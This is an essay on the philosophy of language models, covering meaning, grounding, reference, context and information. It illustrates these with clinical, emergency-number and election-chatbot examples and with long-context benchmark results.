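The staff who checked those 1,000 sentences assumed that each one meant something. Philosophers disagree about where that meaning comes from, and some think it exists only in readers' minds. People tend to confuse three questions here. Does "The patient's potassium is dangerously high" mean something in English? Did the model mean anything by it, as a nurse who said the same words would? Does the model understand it?

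Whether a sentence has meaning, whether its producer understands it, and whether its producer means it are separate questions. A lift that announces "Doors closing" produces a meaningful English sentence, but nobody supposes that the lift understands it. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage understands the word but doesn't mean it as a claim that the theatre is burning. People arguing about language models often answer one of these questions and then claim to have answered another.

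### Symbols without a world

The best-known argument against machine understanding is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. The people outside find the answers as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of it. A computer has only its program to go on, just as the person has only the rule book, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not know any Chinese. Whoever is right, the answers are in good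 Chinese, and the people outside can believe them or find them false.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a narrower question, which he called the symbol grounding problem: how could the symbols inside a machine be about anything, whether or not the machine understands them? Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find only more Chinese in each entry, and would never get from the words to an actual horse or cup of tea. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to the senses, through stored images of how objects look and stored features that sort objects into categories. He doesn't require this for every word, because definitions could supply the rest of the dictionary once about a thousand words were grounded directly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that connecting the word "horse"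 to an image of a horse only connects one representation to another, and leaves unexplained what makes the image an image of horses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring desert islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, and they think that nobody can reconstruct those intentions from the expressions alone.

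Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, which counts against the prediction. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. The octopus then no longer fails at anything, and the argument rests on the intuition that its messages have no meaning beyond what the castaways read into them. Specialists don't all share that intuition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, about half of whom agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

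### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject an assumption behind the octopus story, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. Engineers understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists, and "justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to justice. Piantadosi and Hill defend conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text is full of evidence about those relations because people use the concepts when they write. A model could therefore acquire much of the meaning of "potassium" from the word's relations to "electrolyte", "heart" and "banana". Whether a particular model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so nobody can tell just by looking at its architecture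 or training data.

The linguist Christopher Manning argues that meaning is a matter of degree, and that a word's links to objects and to other words both contribute to it. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but knows that it resembles an oboe, has part of the word's meaning.

Relations among words don't settle what the words are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both said the same things about "water" and drew the same inferences, but their word referred to XYZ and ours to H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take the case to show that inferences are not enough to determine what a word refers to, though some capacity for inference may be necessary.

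Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that if meaning depends on the whole network, changing one part could change every meaning in it. They also note that Ned Block, the philosopher who developed the theory, required the network to connect at its edges to sensory input and behaviour, and a model that handles only text has neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly concludes that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world.

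The relational view explains well why a model given "hyperkalaemia" can write "high potassium". It is much less able to explain why that description is false for a patient whose potassium level is 4.4, because a network of words doesn't include the patient's blood sample.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen look for the missing connection outside the speaker's head. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness.

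But Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He met the name in an article that consisted of that one mistaken sentence, and the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If his word referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. Instead, the word refers to Peano through a chain of use. People used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and eventually it reached the article Luke read. Saul Kripke and Putnam worked out this view, called externalism, in the 1970s. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

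A model trained on the sentence Luke read takes in a word with the same history. Sceptics say that a model receives only form, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms already had a history of referring, which can determine what they refer to even if the model has no access to it. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. The model's ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does.

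Kripke also required speakers to *intend* to use a name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such requirement must be easy enough for a small child to meet, and they leave open whether models meet it. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can stand in for the intention, because its developers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat models as a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the texts people wrote. One difficulty they found for their own view is that a model can coin a name for something new, such as one part of a picture it has just composed from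 typed characters, and a new name has no earlier use to inherit. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, also defended externalism about AI, but they thought its standard versions were too specific to humans and would need reworking first.

The historical account works best for words like "potassium". Chemists gave an element that name two centuries ago, and textbooks and laboratory reports have continued the chain of use since. No such history ties the phrase "the patient" to a particular person. It refers to whoever the situation makes relevant. A model can therefore inherit the phrase's meaning from its training text, but not its referent on a given occasion.

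### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words. They say that for a state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state *because* it carried that information.

The second condition explains how mistakes are possible. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the cell stood for whatever made it fire, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. It can be wrong because evolution kept it for helping frogs catch flies, just as the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept animals alive.

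On this account, text supplies the information because people who live in the world wrote it. Text connects a model to the world only indirectly, but most people's connection to enriched uranium is also indirect, and they can still talk about it. The selection comes mainly from the training that follows text prediction. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In a simplified case where the judges always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods, training strengthens whatever internal states help to produce accurate answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A state can fail at its function without losing it, so a model that sometimes gets the facts wrong can still have states with this function.

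The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure, added after a model is already impressive, should determine whether its outputs are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because many simple organisms have internal states that represent things, and a system could produce impressive text without any such states.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a more damaging objection. Theories of this type became credible by explaining animals that had to find food and escape predators. A frog that mistakes bees for flies gets stung, whereas a model that misstates a potassium level loses nothing unless a human judge notices. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from the judges. In the ward example, if judges compare summaries with a record that reads 6.1, training favours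 "6.1" whatever is in the patient's blood, so the function it creates may be to track records, or simply to satisfy judges. Pupils also learn from teachers' corrections, but unlike the model they experience the consequences directly when a teacher is wrong.

The account also implies that outputs alone can't show whether a model's states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that by chance has the same parameters as a trained one. It would write the same text with the same probabilities, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because the model has no history of training.

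### A board that nobody showed the model

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction might be enough by itself in some domains. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises the descriptions.

The main evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opposing discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on transcripts of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. As Millière and Buckner explain, researchers then looked for the board inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe could recover the position, but that alone would show only that the information was present. So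 Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the internal numbers to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. According to The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*, this held whether or not a model had been trained on ordinary text first.

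A model can be highly accurate without having one consistent picture of the game. Later work that Millière and Buckner cite suggests that the original Othello model relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer. Othello is also an unusually favourable case because the moves so far completely determine the board, whereas no amount of earlier text determines a patient's potassium level this morning.

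These experiments are evidence against the claim that training on text can produce only patterns of words, but they don't show what the recovered structure is about. The same internal map would work for a game with identical rules played with red and blue coins. It is presumably a map of Othello because the transcripts came from Othello, which is the explanation the historical account gives.

### Borrowed grounding

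Floridi and colleagues accept that text mirrors the structure of the world and that models exploit this, but they deny that doing so amounts to grounding. In their view, models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the training text had already connected the words to things by perceiving and handling those things and answering to others for what they said about them.

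Their diagram of the human route includes an arrow for experience, x: H → W, from a person's situation to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. People can also move from the sentence "snow is white" to snow itself and check one against the other, which philosophers call disquotation. They argue that a model only re-quotes, recombining strings that people have used. The reader takes the step from the output to a claim about the world. They similarly reply to Piantadosi and Hill that models do have systematic relations between their internal states, but that in people those relations rest on bodily experience and social practice.

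The weak point of this argument is that people borrow meaning too. People today can refer to Peano without having met him, and Floridi and colleagues themselves allow that reading reliable documents can connect a writer to Paris. So being indirect doesn't disqualify a model's connection to the world. The remaining difference is that people, unlike text-only models, have direct contact with some things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this difference is substantial.

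Mandelkern and Linzen test whether a speaker must perceive the world for their words to refer to it. They imagine a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and they expect most people to agree that his words refer. They may be right, but Izzy also wants to get out, and that desire may influence readers' judgment.

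*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) comes close to combining the two positions. It holds that if a model's states refer at all, they do so because human practice has left traces in the relations among words, and training has turned those traces into stable numerical relations. Both sides agree that people gave a word like "potassium" its meaning. They disagree largely about whether the connection between word and world that a model inherits from people belongs to the model.

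### Images, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's outputs to be about the world. CLIP, for example, was trained only to match pictures with captions, so it is doubtful that its states acquired the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't help either if a separate system controls the robot's movement. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière give more weight to recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully, which makes them much closer to the frog's.

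Floridi and colleagues are not persuaded, because they regard a photograph as one more representation that people made and think a robot processes sensor data instead of experiencing anything. In a 2025 experiment, Wu and colleagues separated tokens describing a scene from tokens of ordinary language. A matching scene made the corresponding word more probable than co-occurrence alone would predict, and disabling some of the attention components that carried the scene information made the predictions worse. By the same reasoning, Floridi and colleagues consider this a link between two sets of representations. But when a person looks at a cup, the brain also receives only signals from the retina. If the difference is that people *experience* the cup, the argument is now about consciousness as much as meaning.

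Images can help in practice whichever side is right. *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* (2025) reports that training on board images and move sequences together improved performance and robustness.

Floridi and colleagues class the result of a search or database query as more content for the model to process, which is correct but incomplete. Training text connects a model only to potassium in general. When a query returns "6.1" from a patient's record, a chain of causes runs from that patient's blood, through the analyser and the record, to the sentence on the screen. The query leaves the meaning of "potassium" unchanged but connects the sentence to the patient, which no amount of general training could do.

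### Is anyone asserting it?

A nurse who tells a doctor that a patient's potassium is high has made an assertion. The doctor can ask how she knows, and can blame her if she made it up. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats this accountability as part of meaning something, and Floridi and colleagues use his view to argue that models assert nothing. Reto Gubelmann disagrees, arguing that training on human feedback brings models into rule-governed practices, and that this gives their words meaning in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense of meaning as use. Floridi and colleagues reply that negative feedback only changes a model's parameters, and that the model can't consider whether the feedback was a good reason to change.

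Cappelen and Dever took the opposite side in 2025. In Millière and Buckner's summary, they argue that people can reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and that models answer questions by that everyday standard. They also argue that answering makes sense only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answered is also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. One worry is that the everyday standard developed among people, whose fluent answers are accompanied by beliefs. Whether the same is true of models is the point in dispute. A more cautious position, fictionalism, treats talk of what a model believes as a useful pretence.

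People learn most of what they know through testimony, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe language models as another link in the chain of people telling each other things. This description fits a model that accurately repeats the laboratory's figure, because the laboratory did report it. It fits "dangerously high" less well if no clinician ever made that judgement, because the doctor would then be relying on something nobody had told anyone.

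Someone can still be held responsible for an output. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a refund rule, although no employee had vouched for the rule beforehand. A nurse who reports to a doctor normally vouches for the report and can be held responsible for it afterwards.

### Truth without a speaker

When a language model writes "The patient's potassium is dangerously high," a doctor judging whether that is true has to know what the sentence means in English, which patient and time it refers to, and what that patient's potassium was at that time. The doctor does not need to know what the model intended or understood.

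The rival accounts can all agree that the sentence expresses a claim that a blood test can contradict. Floridi and colleagues say that the reader supplies the interpretation, but the reader follows the conventions of English and can't decide that "high" means low. Mandelkern and Linzen say that the history of the words may already have fixed what they refer to. Even the ants' trail yields a false claim about Peano if someone reads it as English, although the ants asserted nothing.

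Suppose chance produced an exact duplicate of the hospital's model, and it wrote the same 1,000 sentences from the same records. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that its internal states were about nothing. The staff would still compare its sentences with fresh blood samples and find 951 of them true. They would need to investigate the model's understanding only if a sentence was about the model itself, such as "I understand your question", and they would first have to know what that sentence meant in English.

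## Which context does a model have, and which does it lack?

A reader needs context to know which patient and what time the sentence "The patient's potassium is dangerously high" refers to. A language model receives only the context that a person or program has turned into tokens. Those tokens may not include a fact the answer depends on, but the model can still produce a fluent answer.

### What the words leave open

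In the 1970s the philosopher David Kaplan explained how words such as "I", "here" and "now" work by separating an expression's character from its content. The character is a rule that competent speakers know, such as that "here" refers to the speaker's location. The content is what the rule yields on a particular occasion. Character is therefore a function from contexts to contents, where a context includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. If someone in Leeds says "It is raining here now" at noon on Monday, the content is that it is raining in Leeds at noon on Monday. Someone who says the same words in Lyon makes a claim about Lyon, which may be false even if the claim about Leeds is true.

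A model can learn the characters of words like "now" from text, because they are conventions and people's writing follows them. Training can't supply the place and time of a future user. Text that people read later adds a complication, which philosophers discuss using the answering machine message "I'm not here now." By Kaplan's rule, this sentence should be false whenever anyone says it, but callers understand the recording because they take "now" to mean the time of their call. Similarly, if a search tool fetches a web page in 2026 that was written in 2024 and mentions "this year's election", the person or model reading it has to work out which year that means.

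Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher writing in the 1970s, described context as common ground, which is what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted. He represented it as the set C of possible worlds in which all their shared assumptions hold. If someone asserts a proposition P and the others accept it, the new set is C ∩ P, the worlds in C where P is also true. Shared assumptions also let speakers leave things out. Someone who asks "Can I still register?" takes for granted a coming election, a particular state and today's date. Two neighbours share those assumptions. Someone typing the question into a chatbot may expect the model to have them too, but the wording doesn't show whether it does.

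### Co-text and the situation of use

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses a distinction from linguistics to describe what models receive. Co-text, the text around an expression, is only one part of its context. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the surrounding sentences may not show which. Durt thinks that people who say models understand context often mistake co-text for the whole of context, since a model computes only numerical relations among tokens.

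People wrote the models' training text in real situations, so its patterns are bound up with those situations. For this reason, Durt doesn't conclude that models merely parrot the text. The patterns also let co-text compensate for a good deal of missing context. For example, if someone complains about a six-hour wait in A&E without naming a country, a model can make British answers more probable, because "A&E" is the usual British name for a hospital emergency department. This relies on what is usual, so it fails in unusual cases, such as when a British tourist writes "A&E" about a hospital in France. Durt also thinks nobody could put all of the context into words, because there is too much of it and it differs too much from text.

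One objection is that current systems receive far more than typed words. A chatbot may get a photograph, the phone's location, earlier conversations, retrieved documents and the results of tools. Durt answers that sensors would give a model only "more co-text", and that it makes no fundamental difference to the model whether the data are real or synthetic. He is right that everything reaches the model as input of the same general kind. But he stretches "co-text" from surrounding text to anything a model can receive, which makes it true by definition that no equipment could supply context. The source of the input matters a great deal to the person relying on the answer. A phone's location reading, unlike its owner's vocabulary, changes when the owner crosses a border.

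Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, a study of generative AI in workplaces, are more willing to say that systems have context. They count the instructions that operators place before a user's text and the training that gives a system a particular role towards the user. But they think developers and users mean different things by "context". Developers mean data they can add to a request, while users mean something people establish as they interact. Context in this second sense can change when a colleague joins the conversation.

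Developers use the term "context window" for the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. This usually includes the operator's instructions, the conversation, any retrieved documents and the model's own output so far. The number measures how much co-text the model has room for. A window of a million tokens can hold several novels and still lack the user's country, which one short line could supply.

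### An ambulance in two countries

The answer to "Which number do I call for an ambulance?" depends on where the caller is. It is 999 or 112 in the United Kingdom, 15 or 112 in France, and 119 in Japan. (This ignores mobile phones that redirect foreign emergency numbers.) If a model receives only the question, the numbers it can safely give depend on where the question might have come from.

| Where the asker might be | Numbers that work in every case |
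|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 999, 112 |
| France | 15, 112 |
| United Kingdom or France | 112 |
| United Kingdom, France or Japan | none |

This is the intersection rule of Floridi and colleagues, which also applied to the two doctors with different patients. If p⁻¹(c′) is the set of all situations h that could have led someone to type the prompt c′, the safe output is

⋂ P_human(h), for all h in p⁻¹(c′)

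where P_human(h) is again the human set for situation h, and ⋂ keeps only what all the sets have in common. For London and Lyon, {999, 112} ∩ {15, 112} = {112}. In category theory, the branch of mathematics that they use, this is a right Kan extension. Here that means the most a system could say in reply to a prompt while remaining sound for everyone who might have typed it.

Floridi and colleagues prove that an answer within the intersection is sound for each asker. A sound answer must also be in the intersection if every situation produces a different prompt, but it may fall outside when several people type the same words. If a model answers "999" to someone in London, the answer is sound on that occasion, but the model would have given the same answer in Lyon. Adding "I'm in Lyon" to the prompt removes London and Tokyo from p⁻¹(c′). With fewer sets to intersect, the result can grow but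 can't shrink, and in this case it grows from nothing to two numbers.

To apply the rule, someone has to decide what counts as one proposition. "Call 999" gives different advice in London and in Lyon, much as "here" refers to different places. But "999 reaches an ambulance in the United Kingdom" is true wherever the reader is, and a person in Lyon could look it up. If such propositions belong to everyone's set, the intersection is no longer empty when Japan joins the list, because a model can safely reply with each country's number. A frightened caller would have to read through that reply, but the rule tests only whether the documents support an answer, not how quickly anyone can use it.

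A model could instead ask which country the person is in. A question asserts nothing, so the rule can't distinguish it from a refusal, although the question leads to a full answer as soon as the person replies "Lyon". The price of asking is delay. If q is the probability that the best immediate answer works, L is the loss when it doesn't, and d is the cost of asking, then asking is better on average when

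(1 − q) × L > d

provided that the reply settles the matter. Say that a wrong number costs 120 seconds and a question costs 10. If 98 per cent of askers are in the United Kingdom, answering "999" at once loses an average of 2.4 seconds, so answering is better. If only 80 per cent are, it loses 24 seconds, and the model should ask. The average can mislead in an emergency, though, since two minutes lost by one caller may do more harm than ten seconds lost by each of fifty. And if everyone is in the United Kingdom or France, "112" is better than either, because it involves no delay and no wrong number.

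Location data would remove most of this ambiguity, but not all of it. A woman in Lyon might be on the phone to her father in Manchester when he collapses. Based on her phone's location, the system would suggest 15 or 112, which both reach French dispatchers when called from France, but she needs a way to reach the British ambulance service from abroad. The system would have her location but lack the information that she needs help for someone elsewhere, which it could get by asking whether the patient is with her.

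### Stored context at work

Developers often try to fill such gaps by storing data about users, including past conversations, files and calendar entries, and adding some of it to later requests. Moss and colleagues examined how well this serves professionals by interviewing 15 frequent users of generative AI in the United States and Canada and having them show how they used it. The participants included a physician, a pharmacist, an accountant and an animator.

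Context consisted largely of documents for some participants, but for others it included things that no file recorded. One asked for places within "walking distance" and another wanted to avoid a "tourist trap", and the meaning of both phrases depended on the person using them.

Moss and colleagues describe two ways in which stored data go wrong. In "context rot", data remain after the circumstances that made them relevant have passed. A user might ask about food allergens because a guest is coming to dinner, and a system might store the question as a fact about the user's own diet. One participant, a biologist, had told ChatGPT that a certain technique suited a type of experiment. When he later asked whether a different technique would be better, it kept recommending the first one, apparently because he had mentioned it earlier.

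"Context collapse" is the mixing of settings that a person needs to keep apart, such as a lawyer's work for two clients. The reported cases are less convincing here. A radiologist asking about a middle-aged man got answers about childhood diseases, and a research analyst looking for doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine got physicists with "Dr" before their names. Moss and colleagues blame the model for merging different contexts. But the radiologist often got more reasonable answers once he added details about the patient, which suggests that the problem was missing information in the prompt. Fifteen interviews with frequent users also can't show how common either problem is. Participants mostly kept contexts apart themselves, using separate conversations or tools for different projects.

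Stale data can be worse than none, as the ambulance example shows. With no location on file, a cautious system would allow for several countries and might answer "112". If the file lists London as the user's home but the user has since moved to Lyon, the system rules out France and may confidently answer "999". Moss and colleagues suggest giving stored items an expiry date and having systems check old items with the user, for instance by asking whether someone who was saving for a house six months ago still is. They didn't test either proposal.

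### Election rules in ten states

American voting rules vary by state and change between elections, so the answers to questions about them depend heavily on place and date. In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online manipulation, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a test of six chatbot models on such questions. For each of ten states, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions based on disputed claims. They asked every model all the questions in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. They set each query's location to the right state, turned web search on, and compared the answers to the ordinary questions with a reference compiled mainly from official sources.

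In English, 71 per cent of the responses to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. The rest were basically correct but were unclear or omitted something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark worst, at 61. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses, although the election was in November 2026.

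An answer can fit the place but be out of date, as happened with Arizona. Voters there can correct a signature that officials fail to match, and a temporary law gives them five *calendar* days after the election to do it. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the older limit of five *business* days. For an election on 3 November, the older limit ends on Tuesday 10 November and the current one on Sunday 8 November, so a voter who relied on the chatbot could arrive two days late. Unlike in the ambulance case, the models had the voter's state, but they lacked, or failed to use, the law in force. All six models did fairly badly on Arizona, and de la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that up-to-date information was hard to find.

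The wording of a question also affected which facts appeared in the answer, even when the relevant law was the same and only the co-text changed. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can verify the signature if the number is missing. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the alternative. Of 36 responses to three other questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the alternative.

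Asking the questions in Spanish has a similar effect, because it changes the co-text while the state, the date and the law stay the same. The share of accurate and complete responses fell from 71 to 55 per cent. About two-thirds of the fall came from answers that were incomplete or hedged rather than wrong. For "Can I vote by mail?", with the name of the state added, the share fell from 77 to 42 per cent. Responses without citations, where the model had probably not searched the web, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

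The Institute chose states with recent changes or disputes, so these error rates are probably higher than the national average. It ran each question only once per model and language, and accessed five of the six models through developers' interfaces instead of the consumer apps. The gap between the languages is based on 900 ordinary responses in each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparisons between states are based on 90 responses per language and are much less certain.

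### When more input makes answers worse

In the formal account, extra information about the asker's situation can enlarge the set of safe answers but never shrink it. But actual models often become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains all the information required to answer.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, distinguish how much input a model accepts from how much it can use. They tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, and gave each model one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for the whole range. The second score was on average 24.3 per cent lower. The drop was only 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but 60.5 per cent for a version of GLM-4.7. Scores fell most on finding information in the input and answering questions from it, and usually fell less on understanding computer code. Some of the drop occurred because the test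 cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, so the scores of those models partly measure how much text fits.

How well a model uses its context depends on the task as well as the length. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish recall, where the answer is somewhere in the input, from state tracking, where the model has to apply a sequence of changes to reach it. In one of their tasks, balls lie under cups, the text describes a series of swaps, and the model has to report where the balls end up. At 512,000 tokens, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on recall. On the cup task and two similar ones, they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code, so a system that can run programs might do much better.

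Reading a patient's chart can also require state tracking. The chart might contain a potassium reading of 6.1, a later note that the sample was damaged, and then a repeat reading of 4.4. A model can find "6.1" by recall alone, but to report the patient's current level, it has to update the first reading using the later entries.

Long inputs can also lead models to make up more answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, though one model's accuracy didn't fall at all. Most models also made up answers more often when asked about people or things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from about 3 per cent to 12 per cent.

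Where a fact appears matters even in much shorter inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of composing text. In inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle. On a separate set of tasks, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent at around 20,000, but the longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder for other reasons. The comparison by position is therefore better evidence than the comparison by length that a model can miss a fact in its input. For example, a note about a damaged sample may have little effect on a model's summary if it is halfway through a long chart, even though it is in the context window.

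## What can an output tell us about the model that produced it?

An output can be poor evidence about its subject but good evidence about the model that produced it. If a summary of a patient's chart leaves out a note about a damaged sample, it misleads the doctor about the patient. An engineer could still learn from the omission, which suggests that the model failed to use a note that appeared halfway through the chart.

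### When a signal carries information

Fred Dretske, who held that information has to be true, also gave an exact condition for when a signal carries it. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The second half of the condition excludes anything the receiver could have been sure of without the signal.

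A statement can carry information, in this sense, beyond what it means. In Dretske's example, Herman's statement that he won't come to a party may also carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host. To carry information about a fact, a signal must also depend on that fact in some lawful way. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm. Similarly, a made-up potassium figure that happens to be right carries no information about the patient.

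Dretske had good reasons for demanding certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that each of two independent facts holds but not that both do, since two probabilities of 0.91 multiply to only about 0.83. Information could also be lost in copying. If a record makes a blood level 0.91 probable, and a model's sentence makes the record 0.91 probable, the sentence may make the blood level only about 0.83 probable, so it would not carry the information even though each step met the threshold. Dretske also thought that a lower threshold would separate information from knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls would have the information that it is red but would not know that it is.

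But few real signals meet Dretske's condition. In *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske, the philosopher Patrick Suppes pointed out that every Geiger counter misses some particles and registers some that aren't there, yet it would be absurd to say that it conveys no information. He expected information to decay as people copy it, and thought a theory of information should allow for that.

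Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), extends the weaker test he had proposed with Piccinini to signals that lower a probability as well as those that raise it. He also makes the test relative to some background data, and measures the change in bits:

log₂ [P(state | signal, background) / P(state | background)]

He reports this change alongside the final probability, because a signal can raise a probability a lot and still leave it low. The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows why both figures matter. The analyser gave high readings for all 50 patients with high potassium and for 30 others whose blood cells had burst. A high reading raises the probability of high potassium from 5 to 62.5 per cent, which is about 3.6 bits, but it fails Dretske's test. Any other reading raises the probability that potassium is *not* high from 95 to 100 per cent, so it passes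 the test, but it adds only 0.07 bits. If the doctor knows that no cells burst in a sample, a high reading passes too, because the 30 false readings are ruled out.

Scarantino accepts the drawback that a belief based on this weaker kind of information need not be knowledge. The drawback seems worth accepting for language models, since their outputs are rarely conclusive evidence of anything interesting.

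### The world, the training text and the model's state

Suppose a model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, but it raises the probability that the training text contained this mistake, or at least that it often mentioned Peano near discussions of incompleteness. The sentence is also evidence about the model's internal state, the numbers it computed while writing. Anyone who knows how sampling works can be certain that the model gave the tokens of "Peano" a probability above zero at that point. This passes Dretske's test, but we learn little about the model from it.

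A reader who has only the sentence can't tell why the model made the mistake, but comparisons can help. Running the prompt a hundred times would show whether "Peano" is the model's usual answer or a rare one. If the mistake disappears when the questioner stops mentioning Peano, the prompt was probably responsible. A search of the training text, where developers allow one, would show whether the model could have picked up the mistake there.

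### "I am in pain"

People have written many descriptions of pain, often after describing an injury or when asked how they feel. A model trained to predict their text will make "I am in pain" probable in similar places. It will do so whether or not it has any experience, because the pain that shaped the text belonged to the writers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) calls such text a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent.

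If a model is equally likely to report pain whether or not it is in pain, the report doesn't change the probability that it is in pain, and Scarantino's measure gives zero bits. The same holds for "I have no feelings" if developers trained the model to write that regardless of its state. Either statement can still be good evidence about the model's training, since a model trained only on chess moves would write neither.

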